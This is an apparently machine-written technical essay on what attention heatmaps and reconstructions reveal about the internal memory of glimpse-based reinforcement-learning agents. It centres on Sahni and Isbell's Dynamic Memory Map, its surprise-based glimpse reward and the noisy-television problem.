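# What attention maps show about the internal models of reinforcement-learning agents

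## Looking, representing and acting: the three things an attention map is asked to show

An attention map shows which parts of its input a neural network weighs most heavily, or where the network is likely to look next. Researchers usually draw one as a heatmap laid over the scene, bright where the values are high. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act by trial and error, these maps are a common way to explain what the trained program does. Some of these programs see only a small part of their surroundings at a time, choose which part to look at, and keep an internal model of the rest. A heatmap of where such a program looks may not show what it knows. That depends on how the map was made and on what "know" means.

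### An agent in a walled room

In a simple example, a walled room drawn as a grid contains an avatar, a goal, and an enemy that moves in a straight line until it hits something and bounces back. The program that steers the avatar is the *agent*, and the room and its contents are the *environment*. At each step the agent picks an action (up, down, left or right), the room changes, and the agent receives a numerical *reward*, such as +1 for reaching the goal or −1 for touching the enemy. The agent's *policy* is the rule that turns its situation into a probability for each action. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, states the usual aim, which is to find the policy with the highest expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The sum has no term for knowing where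 the enemy is, so an agent trained on reward alone learns about the enemy only to the extent that this increases its reward.

The room is fully observable if the agent receives the whole grid at every step, and *partially observable* if it receives only a small square of it. Many different rooms look the same through that square. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two common remedies. The agent can receive its last few observations together, or it can use a recurrent network, whose hidden values carry over from one step to the next. Those values are the agent's *internal state*, or memory. Memory helps even when an enemy is in plain view, because a single still picture shows the enemy's position but not its direction of movement.

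A *world model* is a learned part of the agent that predicts how the surroundings will change, including the parts the agent cannot currently see. The internal state holds the information the agent has stored, and the world model projects it forward in time. If the agent last saw the enemy in column 3, moving right at one column per step, then after two unseen steps a good world model predicts that the enemy is in column 5. In Oh's general scheme, one function updates the recurrent state, an encoder compresses each new observation, a dynamics function predicts the next compressed state without using the next observation, and a decoder turns that prediction back into an image.

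An agent can have an internal state without having a world model, and much of the evidence about attention maps comes from such agents. The term "world model" is ambiguous, however. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) uses it for any simply readable representation of the world's current state inside a network, even if the network does not predict the results of actions. The paper adds that a system built as a world model in the predictive sense need not contain one in this sense. From here on, "world model" has the predictive sense, as in the survey *World Models* (2026). Li and colleagues' definition is better treated as a test of the internal state.

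### Pictures that look alike

Four kinds of picture recur in this literature. All of them can appear as coloured squares over the same room.

| Picture | What goes in | What a bright patch over the enemy displays |
|---|---|---|
| Glimpse heatmap | One small window per step | A high probability that the next window lands there |
| Soft attention map | The whole input, as a weighted average | A large share of that average |
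| Saliency map | Whatever the agent normally receives | A large effect of that patch on the output |
| Reconstruction | The internal state only | An enemy, as the agent's memory has it |

A *glimpse* is an observation limited to a small window whose position the agent chooses. Looking is then an action, which the agent can learn from reward. Learned glimpses in their present form go back to *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* by Mnih, Heess and colleagues (2014). Their agent is a recurrent network whose internal state produces two outputs at each step, the next place to look and the next move. When a game went better than expected, training made every choice in it more probable, including where to look. In a game called Catch, a one-pixel ball falls down a screen of 24 by 24 pixels and the agent slides a two-pixel paddle to meet it. The best agent caught the ball about 85% of the time.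 It had learned to track the ball near the bottom of the screen with its window, although it was rewarded only for catches. No part of it was built to predict where the ball would go, so it had an internal state but no world model. Its sensor fit the definition of a glimpse only loosely, because it took in two wider, coarser patches around a sharp patch of 6 by 6 pixels.

A glimpse heatmap shows the probabilities from which the agent draws its next window. Its possible shapes depend on the agent's design. The 2014 agent drew its locations from a bell curve of fixed width, so a map of it would be a single blob that could move but not change size. The agent in *Hard Attention Control by Mutual Information Maximization* (Sahni and Isbell, 2021) gives every position in the scene its own probability, so its heatmaps can spread, split or follow a wall.

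*Soft attention* takes in the whole input rather than a window. The input is divided into locations with feature vectors $a_i$, and the network passes on the weighted average $z = \sum_i \alpha_i a_i$, where the weights $\alpha_i$ are positive and sum to one. *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015), a study of automatic image captioning, compared this with a "hard" version, in which the network uses the same weights as probabilities to draw a single location. As the survey *Attention Mechanisms in Computer Vision* (2021) explains, $\alpha_i$ can therefore mean either the probability that location $i$ is the right place to focus or the relative importance of location $i$. Suppose the weights are 0.7 on the enemy and 0.3 on the goal. Both versions produce the same heatmap, but under hard attention the agent sees only the enemy on about seven steps in ten, while under soft attention it receives a blend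 of the enemy and the goal on every step.

A *saliency map* can be made for a network that has no attention mechanism. The researcher computes it from outside the network, for instance by blurring one patch of the input after another and recording how much the output changes. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, describe such maps as a way to find which features of an observation influence behaviour, but decline to use them because the results can depend on subjective interpretation. Some methods combine attention with saliency. *OGAM* (2026), a monitoring method for robots that follow written instructions, weights the network's own attention by its influence on the predicted action and then adds up the weighted attention on each object.

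### Three questions put to one map

Someone reading a heatmap may want to know where the agent takes in information, what its internal state contains, or what its action depends on. The answers can differ, as the walled room shows. If the agent glimpses the goal once, stores its position and never looks at it again, the glimpse heatmap is dark over the goal, even though the goal is in the internal state and every move depends on it. If a wall cuts the enemy off from the avatar, the agent may go on checking the enemy, and the map stays bright there even though no sighting would change the route.

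Published readings of attention maps include claims about looking, representing and acting. The most modest reading is in *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026), which compares three robot policies on matched camera images. When a robot wipes a board, one policy's attention falls on the writing left beside the eraser. The paper offers this as qualitative evidence of where the policy attends, which is a claim about looking.

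In *GuidedVLA* (2026), attention moves from an object to a container as the robot carries the object towards it. The paper says this demonstrates a "semantic understanding of task progression", which is a claim about what the network represents. But a network that only weighted whatever was nearest the gripper could produce much the same shift. The runs shown are also all successful, so they don't show whether the pattern breaks when the robot fails.

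Some papers use attention maps to draw conclusions about how an agent will act. In *WorldGuide* (2026), wall tiles and countertops receive little attention, and the paper concludes that the model has "strong immunity to visual distractor noise". Immunity would mean that the robot acts the same way when the clutter changes, which a map of the unchanged scene can't establish. Even in the plain weighted average above, an input with a small weight can change the result if its feature value is large. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) similarly treats attention as a measure of how important each input is to the policy. Its maps come from a dodgeball game with walls and enemies that closely resembles the walled room. One of its agents attends only to the squares around itself, and the paper interprets this as an abstraction that will carry over to new levels.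 Removing a distant enemy and checking whether the agent's move changes would directly test how important that enemy is to the policy.

*MNIST-PRO* (2026) measures the gap between taking information in and representing it by asking general-purpose AI models to identify handwritten digits, seen either whole or through glimpses. Models that recognise the whole image well do much worse with glimpses, even when they can look back at every glimpse so far. With several digits to read, none passed 30% accuracy. Gemini-3.7-Flash reached 28% while keeping a grid map of what it had seen, and Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview reached 20% with written notes. These models are not agents trained by reinforcement learning to steer a window over a room, but we could still learn little about the scene they had put together from a perfect record of where they looked.

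### When an agent "has modelled" the enemy

The claim that an agent "has modelled" something can be weak or strong. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, sorts uses of the word "representation" by what they require. Some researchers require only that an internal state carry information about a thing. Others require that the information be relevant and in a form that a later process could use, and still others that the system actually use it. The retina's output, for example, carries the identity of an object in view, but in a form that needs much more processing. Three increasingly strict standards are useful for judging whether an agent has modelled the enemy in the room.

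The lowest is decodability: a researcher can read the enemy's position off the internal state using a *probe*, a small model trained to output the position from that state. Li and colleagues attach two conditions. The probe must be simple, often linear, because an elaborate one could work out the position by itself, and an equally simple probe must fail on the raw input. If an agent receives the whole grid, its input already includes the enemy's position, so finding it again inside the network shows little. Partial observation does not remove this problem. Li and colleagues cite a theorem of Takens by which, for well-behaved systems, a long enough run of single-number readings contains a faithful copy of the full state. For an agent that stacks its recent observations, the fair comparison is therefore a probe on the stack.

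Persistence also requires the decoded position to stay correct while the enemy is outside the window. Remembering the last position is enough for walls and the goal, but the enemy keeps moving, so its stored position has to be updated. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) show that an object can be easy to decode from a model yet persist only briefly in its predictions. They studied V-JEPA 2, a video model that predicts the hidden parts of a clip and is not a reinforcement-learning agent. A linear probe on its encoder, the part that processes visible frames, detected a ball without error. They then hid the strip along which the ball was rolling and compared the model's prediction for the strip with two futures, one with the ball still there and one without it. In one of the model's three sizes, the prediction was nearer the future with the ball in 92% of scenes at the moment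 of hiding, but in none 0.27 seconds later. A faint trace of the ball remained, but it was too weak to change which future was nearer. When most of the surrounding picture was hidden as well, as in the model's original training, the same version kept the ball for 1.1 seconds.

Their retraining experiments suggest that a predictor can remember a hidden object but get its motion wrong. After further training on natural video with regions that disappear partway through a clip, the predictor kept favouring the moving ball for 1.1 seconds. But when it was also offered a third future, with the ball stopped where it was last seen, it favoured that one in 77% of scenes at 0.8 seconds and the rolling ball in only 18%. An agent like this would remember that a room has an enemy but expect the enemy to be where it was last seen, and so could walk into it.

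Errors in a stored position are also informative. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts Harding's three criteria for saying that a pattern of activity represents something: the pattern carries information about it, the network uses that information, and the pattern can misrepresent it. If the enemy bounces off a stretch of wall that the agent has never seen, but the decoded position continues through the wall, the mistake is good evidence that the agent was predicting the enemy's path.

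The strictest standard is causal effect, meaning that changing the stored position changes what the agent predicts or does. This standard is needed because, as Li and colleagues point out, an internal state could hold a perfect map of the room in one half while the output depends only on the other half. Every probe would find the map, even though it had no effect on the output. Testing for an effect requires an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the environment, the input or, as here, the internal state. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets out a clean design for testing effects on predictions. It alters the velocity of one of two objects, as encoded in a world model's 192-number hidden state, then lets the model run on with no new observations that could correct the edit.

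For actions, the clearest case is a maze agent that looks for cheese. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found eleven channels in the agent's network that track where the cheese is. When they replaced the values in those channels with values from a maze whose cheese was elsewhere, the agent's preferred move at a key junction changed in 40% of mazes, compared with 11% when the values came from a maze with cheese in the same place. Raising a single value out of 32,768 often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze. But the edits could not steer it to some places, and moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, which suggests that there were other mechanisms the researchers had not found.

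That agent sees the whole maze at every step and has no world model. It meets the causal standard for an object that is never out of sight, so persistence is not tested. The same is true of the agent Bush and colleagues studied, which plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban with the full board in view. Their edits changed the route it planned and, as a result, the route it took. Passing the causal test, the strictest of the three, therefore does not guarantee passing the middle one, persistence. To make the full claim about an enemy outside the window, a researcher would need to show that the enemy's position can be decoded, that the decoded position stays right while the enemy is hidden, and that altering it alters what the agent predicts or does.

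It is unclear how much of that claim an attention map can support. A bright patch over the enemy might show only that the agent is likely to look there. It might also be a reliable sign that the agent's internal state represents the enemy's position, or that its next move depends on that position. The answer may differ between an agent that looks where it predicts its world model will be wrong and one that looks where looking has earned reward.

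## How a glimpse agent builds an internal map and a heatmap

Sahni and Isbell designed their agent to look where its world model is likely to be wrong. It has a memory laid out like the scene, a learned model that moves the remembered objects, a decoder that draws the memory as a picture, and a glimpse heatmap. Readers can therefore compare the heatmap with the picture of the agent's memory. Sahni and Isbell tested the agent in a walled room like the one described earlier and in PhysEnv, a two-dimensional physics game that Du and Narasimhan introduced in *Task-Agnostic Dynamics Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The full PhysEnv scene is a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels, and the agent's window covers 21 by 21 pixels, or 6.25% of the scene.

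### One step, in order

The memory, which Sahni and Isbell call the Dynamic Memory Map, is a grid of learned features, written $\mu_t$ at step $t$. It is empty when an episode begins. In PhysEnv the grid has 21 by 21 cells, and each cell stands for a block of 4 by 4 pixels. The window is 21 by 21 pixels, so it spans only about five cells in each direction.

A step starts with the *reconstruct* module $R$, which expands the map into an image of the whole scene:

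$$\tau_t = R(\mu_t)$$

The agent has not yet looked at anything in this step, so $\tau_t$ is a prediction of the true scene $s_t$. Next the agent chooses a window position $l_t$ and receives $o_t$, the part of $s_t$ inside that window. The *write* module enters this observation in the map:

$$\mu_t^w = (1 - C_t) * \mu_t + C_t * B(W(o_t), \mu_t)$$

$W$ encodes the observation, and $B$ blends the result with the map's existing values. $W$ and $B$ are both stacks of convolutions, which apply the same small filter across a grid. The mask $C_t$ is 1 under the window and 0 elsewhere, and $*$ multiplies cell by cell. The map therefore takes the blended values under the window and keeps its old values elsewhere. The superscript $w$ marks the map after writing.

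The agent then makes its move $a_t$, and the *step* module $S$ predicts the map for the next moment:

$$\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + S(\mu_t^w, a_t)$$

$S$ is the world model in this design. It works on the whole map, so it can keep moving remembered objects while the window is elsewhere, and it receives $a_t$ because the agent's move changes the avatar's position. The printed equation adds the output of $S$ to $\mu_t$, the map before writing, but the paper's text and diagram describe advancing the written map, $\mu_t^w$. Under the printed equation, a new observation could reach the next map only through $S$, which would have to carry over what the agent had just seen as well as predict movement. If the first term should be $\mu_t^w$, $S$ only has to supply the changes.

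In the walled room, two successive glimpses of the enemy let the map store the enemy's direction as well as its position. If the window then moves from the enemy to the goal, the write does not change the enemy's cells, and $S$ should keep moving the enemy along its path on the map.

Much of this structure comes from Du and Narasimhan's SpatialNet, which also keeps a grid memory and updates it with convolutions, so information about an object is stored at that object's location. On a measure of objects lost during prediction, SpatialNet scored 0.13, against 1.0 for a model that compressed each frame into a single vector. But SpatialNet receives the whole frame at every step and does not use the agent's actions. *Neural Map* (2017) gives an agent with partial views a grid memory, but the agent can write to it only at its own position. In the Dynamic Memory Map, the write location moves independently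 of the avatar.

### Errors counted only under the window

Training compares the reconstruction with the observation, and only inside the window. The write loss measures how well the map reproduces what the agent has just seen, using a second reconstruction $\tau_t^w = R(\mu_t^w)$:

$$L_w = C_t * \lVert \tau_t^w - o_t \rVert_2$$

The step loss measures how well the map predicted what the next window would contain, before that observation enters it:

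$$L_s = C_{t+1} * \lVert \tau_{t+1} - o_{t+1} \rVert_2$$

A system could get the write loss close to zero by copying each observation and forgetting it a step later. In one variant Sahni and Isbell tried, the write error fell almost to zero while the error over the whole scene stayed high. The step loss is the stricter test, and the mismatch it measures is the agent's surprise, which is also the reward for choosing where to look. Two small penalties, each with a weight of 0.01, discourage large values in the written map and in the output of $S$.

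Sahni and Isbell minimise the sum of these losses over a whole run. If the window returns to a place after ten steps, training can use an error there to correct both the original write and the predictions made since. Training therefore favours persistent memories, but only at places the window revisits. Elsewhere, a remembered wall can fade or a remembered enemy can drift off course without adding to the loss, so the parts of the reconstruction that the agent seldom checks have had the least correction.

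The vision model in *CanViT* (Berreby, Du and colleagues, 2026) also writes its glimpses into a scene-wide grid, but its loss covers the whole scene after every glimpse, including regions the model has never seen. The targets are features that another vision model computed from the full image. CanViT learns from still images and has no module for predicting movement. Sahni and Isbell trained on recorded episodes, so they also had full scenes available, but their loss uses only the part of each scene that falls under the window. For PhysEnv, they recorded 500,000 steps by an already trained agent, because one moving at random died too quickly.

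### Two agents reading one map

One agent decides where to look and another decides where to move. The *glimpse agent* receives $\mu_t$, the map before the observation, and its probabilities for the window's position make up the heatmap. The *acting agent* receives $\mu_t^w$, the map after the observation, and chooses a move to earn the task's reward. Neither agent receives the full scene, and each step allows only one glimpse. In the main experiments, Sahni and Isbell first trained the glimpse agent and the map without task reward. They then froze both and trained the acting agent, so learning the task could not change how the system computed its map or heatmap.

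The heatmap is thus computed only from the internal state. If two rooms have so far given the agent the same glimpses at the same positions, while it made the same moves, its maps and heatmaps will be identical, however much the unseen parts of the rooms differ. An enemy that has not appeared in any glimpse cannot by itself raise the heatmap's values at its location. If those values are high anyway, the cause must be what the agent has stored or predicted, or what training taught it about where enemies tend to be. In a saliency map over a fully visible image, by contrast, bright patches may be a response to the current image.

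In this sense the heatmap is a readout of the internal state. The reconstruction is another readout of the same state, but the glimpse agent does not use it and works from the map itself. The two readouts can draw on different information. For instance, the map may hold the enemy's direction of travel, which could affect where the agent looks next without appearing in the reconstruction.

Sahni and Isbell's video page, *hard attention control*, describes an episode in which the two readouts differ from the start. The first glimpse goes to the goal even though the map is empty and the reconstruction is blank. The first goal of every episode is in the same place, and the glimpse agent has learned to look there. That knowledge must have been in the glimpse agent's own weights, not in the empty map. A heatmap can therefore also reflect learned habits that inspecting the internal state would not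 reveal.

The order of events also matters when a heatmap is used to explain a move. Suppose the heatmap shows heat over a corridor, a glimpse there reveals an enemy, and the avatar turns back. The heatmap explains the glimpse, but the turn depended on the enemy it revealed. The acting agent receives neither the heatmap nor the reconstruction, and it has learned its own way of reading the internal map.

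*TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) describes a world-model agent that follows the same order but uses a soft mask instead of a window. The agent divides each 64 by 64 pixel image into an 8 by 8 grid of patches. A small network uses only the internal state from the previous step to give each patch a value between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies the new image by these values before encoding it. The values need not sum to one, so many patches can be bright at once. As with the glimpse heatmap, an object that has just appeared cannot change the mask until the next step.

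### Reading the three panels

Sahni and Isbell's figures show three panels for successive steps of an episode. The left panel shows the *ground truth*, the real state of the environment, which the researchers read from the simulator. A yellow square marks the window. The middle panel shows the heatmap, and the right panel shows the reconstruction.

The ground-truth panel shows the actual state of the environment, but the agent receives only the part inside the yellow square. Each row marks only the current window, so a reader has to follow the squares through the earlier rows to tell whether the agent last saw an enemy one step ago, twenty steps ago or never.

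The heatmap panel shows where the glimpse was likely to land, but a random draw can put the square on a dim spot. It does not show what the agent expects to find at a bright spot, or whether it expects to find anything.

The reconstruction panel shows what the agent expects, and a reader can compare it with the ground truth at each location. This comparison is most useful for $\tau_t$, the picture from before the glimpse. In $\tau_t^w$, the part under the window should be correct simply because the agent has just copied it. The two panels must also show the same moment. The PhysEnv videos place the reconstruction beside the next full state, and pairing it with the wrong step would make a correctly predicted enemy look misplaced.

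When the reconstruction correctly shows an object outside the glimpse window, this is evidence that the system carries information about the object, but the agent may never have observed it. In the PhysEnv episode on the video page, the reconstruction shows the avatar in the right place before any glimpse has landed on it. The avatar starts every episode at the same spot, and the step module receives its moves. After the avatar collects the goal, the reconstruction places the next goal slightly below the old one. A glimpse shows that this spot is empty, and the predicted goal jumps to the far left, where another glimpse confirms it. The write changes only the cells under the window, so the new prediction presumably came from the step module.

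A reader can't tell a guess like this from a memory by looking at the panel. The reconstruction is a single picture with no measure of confidence, and Sahni and Isbell's derivation assumes equal uncertainty at every pixel. Uncertainty can therefore appear only as blur. For example, if an enemy is equally likely to be in either of two squares, the picture with the lowest expected squared error shows an enemy at half intensity in both.

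### When an object is missing from the reconstruction

Sahni and Isbell train the decoder $R$ jointly with the memory. An object missing from the reconstruction may therefore be absent from the map, or the map may encode it in a form that $R$ fails to decode.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) explains how information can be present but unusable. An encrypted message contains a lot of information about the sender's plans, but a reader without enough computing power to break the code can extract none of it. The theory therefore measures information relative to a given family of predictors. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a network's representation can contain a lot of total information about something but little that a given family can use, if the encoding is highly nonlinear.

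The ambiguity matters in practice for Dreamer, a family of world-model agents that learn their internal state partly by reconstructing images. In *Dreaming*, Okada and Taniguchi (2020) observed that small or thin objects were often missing from Dreamer's reconstructions or in the wrong place, a problem they call "object vanishing". Such objects cover so few pixels that leaving them out adds little to the reconstruction error. They concluded that the internal state itself lacked the information. As evidence, they removed the decoder and trained the agent to match each state to its own image among others, and the new agent outscored Dreamer on five tasks where objects had vanished. Neither agent uses a decoder to choose its actions, so the gain suggests a better internal state. But the new agent also trained on randomly cropped images and had an extra linear prediction model, both of which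 Okada and Taniguchi found indispensable. The comparison doesn't show whether the original state had lost the objects or held them in a form that was hard to use.

Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) make the same diagnosis in *R2-Dreamer* and also remove the decoder. Their agent improved substantially on tasks with very small targets, including one they had shrunk to a third of its usual size, and it can act on such targets without producing a picture of them.

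This problem affects the Dynamic Memory Map less for objects that its window covers. A 4-by-4-pixel object takes up about 0.2% of a full PhysEnv image but 3.6% of the window, so it makes up a much larger share of the error when the window covers it. This doesn't help with objects that the window rarely covers. In TaskSense, an object can also be missing from the reconstruction because the mask has darkened it. The decoder receives the mask as an input and learns to redraw only the masked image, so it isn't trained to draw the darkened objects. TaskSense's attention map and its reconstruction are therefore not independent evidence about what the agent has stored.

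Some researchers keep the decoder separate from the agent's learning. In *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL* (2019), a decoder draws a top-down map from the agent's internal state without affecting the agent's training. *Influence-aware Memory Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a decoder trained only after the policy had finished learning. The agent saw a small box within a traffic scene, yet the decoder could reconstruct the entire screen fairly well from the agent's current view and memory. The agent had stored that information without being trained to help the decoder. A jointly trained decoder cannot show this, because its errors push the memory to hold whatever the decoder has to draw.

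A separate decoder can still mislead, since it may learn what scenes usually look like and draw that. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) controls for this by comparing two ways of predicting the next state. One was a small network that used an agent's memory and chosen action, and the other was always guessing the most common next state. At a fork where the agent needed its memory, the network cut the error from 0.46 to 0.17 for one agent and from 0.48 to 0.28 for another. For an agent with no memory, the network did no better than the guess.

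The same approach could help explain why an object is missing from what $R$ draws from the Dynamic Memory Map. A researcher could freeze the map, train a more powerful decoder on it, and test that decoder on new episodes. If the new decoder drew the missing object more accurately than a guess based on typical scenes, the map held information that $R$ failed to draw. Otherwise, the object was probably absent from the map, although a still more powerful decoder might find it.

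## Why heat marks expected error, and what a cold area can mean

The glimpse agent's reward is its surprise, the reconstruction error under its window. It has to choose a position before it can see that error, so training pushes it to predict where the error will be large. A hot area on its heatmap is therefore a place where the agent has learned to expect error. Sahni and Isbell based this reward on the idea that the agent should look wherever it would learn the most about the room. Those places are often the ones with the largest expected error, but not when the error comes from noise.

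### From information to surprise

The derivation starts from *entropy*, written $H$, which measures uncertainty. It is zero when only one outcome is possible and grows as the probability spreads over more outcomes. The *mutual information* between two quantities is the amount by which knowing one lowers the entropy of the other. Sahni and Isbell propose choosing the window position $l_t$ that has the most mutual information with the state at the next step, $s_{t+1}$:

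$$I(s_{t+1}; l_t) = H(s_{t+1}) - H(s_{t+1} \mid l_t) = -\mathbb{E}[\log p(s_{t+1})] + \mathbb{E}[\log p(s_{t+1} \mid l_t)]$$

The first entropy is the uncertainty about the next state before the agent picks a position, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Sahni and Isbell drop the first because computing it would mean averaging over every position the window could have taken, and the agent gets only one glimpse of each state. Dropping it doesn't change which position is best for a single choice, because the uncertainty before the glimpse is the same whichever position the agent then picks.

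The remaining term needs a probability for the next state, but the system produces only a picture. Sahni and Isbell therefore treat the reconstruction $\tau_{t+1}$ as the centre of a bell curve with a variance of one at every pixel $i$. The log-probability of the real next state is then a constant minus half the squared error:

$$\log p(s_{t+1} \mid \tau_{t+1}) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (s_{t+1}^i - \tau_{t+1}^i)^2 + \text{constant}$$

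By this measure, a position is good if the reconstruction that follows it is accurate over the whole scene. But that error lies in the future and mostly outside the window, so the agent can't measure it. Sahni and Isbell's last step replaces it with an error that the agent can measure. If the agent looks where its current reconstruction is most wrong, they argue, its memory will have fresh information about that region and the next reconstruction will be good there. The glimpse agent's reward becomes

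$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i \in I_t} (s_t^i - \tau_t^i)^2$$

where $I_t$ is the set of pixels under the window. The agent can compute this only after looking, and only for the place it looked at, which is why it has to learn by trial and error where the reward will be high.

### Gaps in the derivation

Sahni and Isbell say openly that their final training objective is not the mutual information they started from. Mutual information can also be expanded the other way round, as $H(l_t) - H(l_t \mid s_{t+1})$. The final objective takes $H(l_t)$ from this expansion and the error term from the first one:

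$$\max \;\; \alpha H(\pi_{\text{glimpse}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i \in I_t} (s_t^i - \tau_t^i)^2, \qquad \alpha = 0.001$$

Here $H(\pi_{\text{glimpse}})$ is the entropy of the glimpse agent's probabilities, so this term rewards a spread-out heatmap. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms include the same bonus to keep an agent trying different actions. Each term comes from a correct formula for mutual information, but their sum is not a correct formula for it.

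The entropy of the bell curve depends only on its width, which Sahni and Isbell fix at one, so under this assumption the remaining uncertainty would be the same wherever the agent looked. A glimpse can still change how close the centre of the curve lies to the real state, and the squared error measures that.

The agent gets new information about the next state from what the window shows, not from the window's position. Moving the window does not change the room, and in the recorded training episodes the next state is the same wherever the agent looks. Given what the agent already remembers, the position alone therefore adds no information about that state. The derivation accounts for what the window shows only indirectly, through the reconstruction. *Active Semantic Perception* (2025), a method for choosing a robot's next viewpoint, defines information gain in terms of the next observation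 instead of its location.

Sahni and Isbell also tried to maximise an approximation to the actual mutual information, using the second expansion, which scores a position highly if someone who knew the state could tell where the agent had looked. They trained a separate network, $q$, to guess the position from the agent's map at two successive steps and the move between them. The glimpse agent's reward was $\log q$, which is highest when the network assigns a high probability to the true position. An unexpected enemy changes the map in a recognisable way, while a well-known wall barely changes it. Heat on this agent's map would mark places where a glimpse noticeably changes the memory.

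This is the variant mentioned earlier that recorded each glimpse almost perfectly but reconstructed the whole scene badly. Sahni and Isbell suspect that its rewards were too noisy because $q$ had to work from the agent's map, which was still changing, rather than from the true state. A poor map led to poor choices of where to look, which gave the map poor training data. The agent could also settle into looking at the same place every time, since that makes the position trivial to guess. Sahni and Isbell add that the method may need extensive tuning. The failure is therefore evidence against this approximation in a small gridworld, but only weak evidence against using mutual information to choose where to look.

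### A wall, an enemy and a flickering light

The switch from future error to current error has the largest practical consequences. A glimpse at a place improves the next reconstruction by the current error there minus the error that will remain after looking. Ranking places by current error is guaranteed to match ranking them by improvement only if the remaining error is the same everywhere. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

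| Place | Expected error now | Expected error after looking | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Enemy | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Flickering light | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The light turns on or off at random at every step, so seeing it now doesn't help predict its next state. An agent that seeks surprise picks the light and gets a reward of 0.50 on every visit, but the total error over the three places stays at 0.91. An agent that seeks error reduction picks the enemy, which lowers the total to 0.56.

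Researchers call this the *noisy television problem*, after an agent that stops exploring because it has found a screen full of static. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) explains it with two kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more experience can reduce it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment or sensors, and more data can't remove it. Surprise is high in both cases, so a reader can't tell from a heatmap trained on surprise which kind made an area hot.

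Sahni and Isbell's original objective should have been less vulnerable to noise, because it concerned information about the *next* state, and the light's current state gives no information about its next one. The attraction to noise arises when current error replaces future error. They acknowledge the problem and leave it to future work, suggesting methods that account for the agent's own actions. One such method measures surprise only in features that help identify which action the agent took, so it can ignore static that the agent doesn't control. But *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes an experiment in which this approach failed once the agent had a remote control for the television. In the walled room, the method might also filter out the enemy, which moves regardless of what the agent does.

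Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, compared several rewards in a gridworld built around this problem. Each square of a 30-by-30 grid shows the agent a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Each square in one half of the grid keeps the same pattern throughout, while squares in the other half show a new random pattern on every visit. The agent walks around while its world model learns to predict the pattern at each square. After 35,000 steps, they measured the model's error on the half with fixed patterns, averaged over five runs.

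| Reward for visiting a square | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| None (random walk) | 2.35 |
| Current error | 7.11 |
| Drop in error after one training update | 2.94 |
| Current error minus a learned estimate of the noise | 1.86 |
| Current error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |

The agent rewarded for current error spent almost all its time among the random patterns. Its final error of 7.11 was about what a model would get by guessing grey for every pixel (7.07), so it had learned almost nothing about the learnable half. The agent rewarded for a drop in error avoided this problem but still did worse than one that walked at random. One update on one random pattern gives a very noisy estimate of how much there is to learn. The best practical method trained a second network to predict how much error would remain at each square and subtracted that from the current error.

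In this experiment, error falls because the world model is trained, whereas in the table of wall, enemy and light it falls because the agent updates its memory of one room. Surprise-seeking is meant to help with both, since Sahni and Isbell argue that looking at hard-to-predict areas also collects useful training data. A glimpse agent could make a similar correction by learning how much error usually remains after it looks at a place. Its heatmap would then be cold over the light, even though its predictions there were the worst in the room.

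Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) treat high surprise as a reason to ignore an observation. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, they added glare, random noise and other faults to the sensors of simulated vehicles and robots, and found that the world model's surprise rose with the strength of the noise. With several sensors, their agent uses the combination that gives the least surprise. With only one, it rejects any frame whose reconstruction error is more than five standard deviations above normal and relies on its own prediction instead. The glimpse agent does the opposite and moves its window toward surprise, so it can get stuck on a broken sensor. But an agent that rejects surprising frames could discard a real and unexpected enemy.

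### An object the agent has never seen

Suppose a second enemy stands in a corner that the window has not yet covered. The reconstruction shows bare floor there, so the actual error is 0.40. But the heatmap depends on the expected error, and nothing in the agent's internal state indicates an enemy. If the expected error is 0.01, the corner is as cold as the wall.

This can happen even if the agent's expectations are accurate on average. If one in forty training rooms had an enemy in that corner, and the error was otherwise zero, the expected error would be 0.40 divided by 40, or 0.01. The agent would have correctly learned that looking there is rarely useful. The corner is then cold because surprises there are rare, but the heatmap alone can't distinguish it from the wall, which is cold because the agent knows what is there. A record of past glimpses would at least show that the agent had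 never checked the corner.

Such a mistake can also last, because the agent is unlikely to look at the corner while it stays cold, and only a glimpse there would correct the reconstruction during the episode. Unvisited areas aren't necessarily cold, though, since the glimpse agent can learn in training where enemies tend to be.

### Why the map can shrink to one spot

A cold area can even have a large expected error, provided that another area has a slightly larger one. A simplified case with a single choice shows why. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, work out the best policy for an agent that makes one choice and pays a penalty for departing from a reference policy. If the reference policy gives every option the same probability, the penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus. With Sahni and Isbell's weight of 0.001, the best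 probability for position $l$ with expected reward $r(l)$ is

$$\pi(l) \propto \exp\left(\frac{r(l)}{0.001}\right)$$

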